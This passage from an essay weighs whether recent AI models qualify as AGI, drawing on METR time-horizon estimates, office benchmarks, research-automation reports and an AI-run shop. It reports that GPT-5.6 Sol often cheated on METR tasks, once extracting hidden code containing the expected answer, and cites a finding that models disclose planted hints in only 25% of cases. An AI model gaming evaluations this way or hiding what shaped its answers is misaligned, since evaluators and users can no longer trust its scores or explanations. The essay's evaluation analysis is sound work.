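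A fairer experiment would give people and models the same questions with the same planted hints, and ask both to write down their reasoning as they went. A model's 25% would look ordinary if people mentioned the hint in 30% of the cases where it changed their answer, but would be a real difference if they mentioned it in 90%. Until someone runs that comparison, the 25% figure is a reason to check a model's explanations, but it doesn't tell us how far the model's reasoning is from ours.

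## Performance in real work

People who define AGI by paid work, as OpenAI's charter does, judge machines by the quality of their work rather than by how they reason, as employers usually judge employees. Some go further and argue that only open-ended work can justify the label. In many jobs, the hard part is deciding what the problem is, gathering the facts needed to solve it and settling what counts as an answer, and whoever writes a puzzle or an exam has already done this.

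### What a job adds to a test

Most benchmarks test little of what a new employee has to do when a manager says, "Sort out the late deliveries." The employee has to find out whether the manager wants a different supplier, an apology to customers or both. The work takes weeks, and a mistake in the first week may not come to light until the fourth. The manager can't check everything, so she needs someone who rarely makes mistakes. She also expects the employee to handle the next such problem faster, having learned which suppliers make excuses.

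Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration that suggests models have become better at handling unclear goals. The task was to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that Astra can ask a useful question but not how often it does.

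Learning on the job is harder for a model because it can learn only from its notes. Huxiu points out that Astra discarded the shorthand it had invented for each ARC-AGI-3 game. An employee would reuse a good notation the following week. A system that starts each job without what it learned on earlier ones can still be very useful, but it will have difficulty with work that depends on years of knowledge about one company and its customers.

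### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure duration and reliability comes from METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

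1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).
2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff then look for cheating and for failures that the test software caused.
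3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

One can write the curve like this:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with h = 12 hours and k = 0.6, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%, on a 12-hour task and about 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 70-minute task. Success reaches 90% only on tasks of about 18 minutes or less.

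A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

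Whether 80% is reliable enough depends on how quickly someone can check the work. Suppose an agent does ten jobs that would each take an employee 70 minutes, and gets eight right. If the employee can check a job in 10 minutes, she spends 100 minutes checking and 140 redoing the two failures, which is four hours instead of nearly twelve. If checking a job takes as long as doing it, she spends more time than she would without the agent.

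### The latest figures

The table gives METR's estimates for three recent models. The first comes from METR's data file, as quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The second comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. In June, METR (2026) published three different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
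| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the attempts that involved cheating | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which took some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to test. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

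Huxiu gives Astra time horizons of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, but these figures probably belong to another model. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and when Metavert read METR's page on 6 October, the last update logged there was from 8 May, almost four months before Astra's release. Huxiu also treats the figures as the time a model can work by itself, a reading that METR explicitly rejects. A large gap between the two horizons is normal, however, so recent models in general can sometimes do a long task, but people can count on them only for much shorter ones.

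On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

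### How far to trust the horizons

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and later that they had doubled about every four months since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28.

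The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. As of January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR warns that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With so few hard tasks left, the results also depend more on technical choices. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent horizons fell by up to 20%.

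Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

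METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" might take an employee who knew the project far less time. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. It expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

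### Computer-use and workplace tests

Companies more often report scores on collections of office and computer tasks. These are OpenAI's figures from September 2026, with each model at its best effort setting:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop jobs, offline tasks only, partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
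| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% | not reported |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | not reported |

Astra leads on all five benchmarks, and its AutomationBench score is more than double Sol's. But OpenAI gives no human scores for any of them. An experienced office worker might score 95% on AutomationBench or 35%, and these scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether Astra can replace that worker.

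The human baseline from the first OSWorld, released in 2024, is not a reliable comparison for Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0. The new version has different tasks and gives credit for partly finished work, and the students who set the baseline had little experience with the software. They completed about 72% of the tasks, and it is a coincidence that Astra's score is almost exactly the same.

The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That result is too old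 to apply to Astra, but the grading method is right for claims about paid work, because clients don't pay a proportional share of the price for an unfinished project.

OpenAI has a similar test called GDPval, in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's on tasks from 44 occupations. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI has not published a GDPval score for Astra. OpenAI may have left it out for many reasons, but GDPval bears more directly on the company's own definition of AGI than anything in the launch tables.

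### Research as a job

AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research, and they can measure their progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

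OpenAI published more detail in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a model after training. So an agent may fail many tasks that would take a person an afternoon, even if it completes some that would take days.

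*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how the forecasts were made, since they convert scores on Epoch AI's capability index into horizons well beyond what METR's tasks can measure. The rest is roughly what one would expect from METR's warnings about messy work.

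Models may still contribute a great deal to real work. METR studied Anthropic's research in October 2026 and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, a research team can work twice as fast because models do the programming while people choose the projects. The economic effect would be enormous, but the system still wouldn't meet the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's charter.

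### An AI shopkeeper

Running a shop takes no rare talent, but it combines most of what benchmarks don't test. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers through the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

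The shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. But it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also failed to learn. After a colleague pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it agreed that a staff discount made no sense, then brought the discount back within days.

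Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on missing tools and instructions. In a second phase, reported in December 2025, it used newer Claude models and gave them customer records, better inventory software and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so it's unclear which change mattered more.

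A later shop in San Francisco did worse. Huxiu reports that the AI in charge fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without accounting for the consequences, and lost $62,000 in four months. The loss alone is weak evidence of poor management, since many new shops run by people also lose money in their first four months. The late rent is stronger evidence because the due date was known in advance.

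### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage on AI progress. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems.

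The judges have yet to rule, so the last column is only a reading of the public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, and know when to laugh | No decisive trial | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | No decisive trial | Open |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventions | No decisive trial | Open |
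| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with its reasoning preserved | Probably, for games that don't need quick reflexes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise for Astra from Harvey, a legal AI company | Open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents have rebuilt a 16,000-line program | Partly |
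| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | An OpenAI model's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem | Arguably, if mathematics counts |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof | Probably |

The program in the sixth row comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR described in April 2026 as evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take people weeks. An agent that rebuilds an existing program can compare its version with the original. It has no such check when it writes a program for a non-programmer who is only partly sure what she wants, and the bet also requires the code to have no bugs. One impressive formalisation isn't enough for the proofs, because Marcus and Brundage suggested 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas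 of mathematics.

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Depending on how strict the judge is, the count might now be anywhere from none to four (games, code, discoveries and proofs). Most of the uncertainty is about the tasks an ordinary adult can do, and it remains largely because nobody has run a careful trial. Testing a system on a few dozen new films and novels, with questions that no review answers, would settle the first two rows in a week.

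To reach the threshold of eight, a system must succeed at the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, which almost no human ever manages. A system that managed only the other seven tasks would fail, although it could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and most experts can. A score of seven would therefore be poor evidence against generality. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because progress in hardware is hard to predict. A win for Brundage would therefore not show whether the system could do manual work.

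### Harnesses, permissions and slow adoption

Defenders of the label can object that poor results at work reflect the model's surroundings more than its ability. An agent may fail because its harness loses information, because the company won't give it a password, or because managers haven't worked out how to use it, and similar obstacles would hold back a brilliant human employee too.

The fact that most people still have jobs doesn't show that AGI isn't here, because companies can be slow to adopt even a capable technology. They took decades to reorganise factories around electric motors, for example. But slow adoption can't explain a low score on AutomationBench. In software, adoption has been so fast that METR had to redesign its study of developers' productivity in February 2026. So many developers now use AI that those willing to take part were no longer typical.

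The harness is a more serious explanation, since better tools evidently helped Anthropic's shop. Evaluators try to rule it out. METR, for example, tries harnesses on a small set of tasks and fixes obvious faults before the main test. Permissions are easier to check, because a record of each attempt should show whether the agent was denied access or made a bad decision, as when the agent running Anthropic's shop let staff talk it into discounts.

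This objection is weakest for OpenAI's own research, because its researchers build the harnesses, control the permissions and want the agents to succeed. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on the agents. Yet the agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The main thing they could still lack is context, such as why the team abandoned an approach or whose code the team distrusts.

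New employees also lack that context at first, but they learn it. Companies give them tools, checklists and a manager too, so it would be unfair to count all such support against a model. A fair trial would give an agent and a new employee the same documents, access and supervisor, and record how much help each needed in the first week and in the twentieth. The agent's early failures would be weak evidence about its ability if it improved as fast as the employee. But if it still needed the same corrections in the twentieth week, better permissions wouldn't help.
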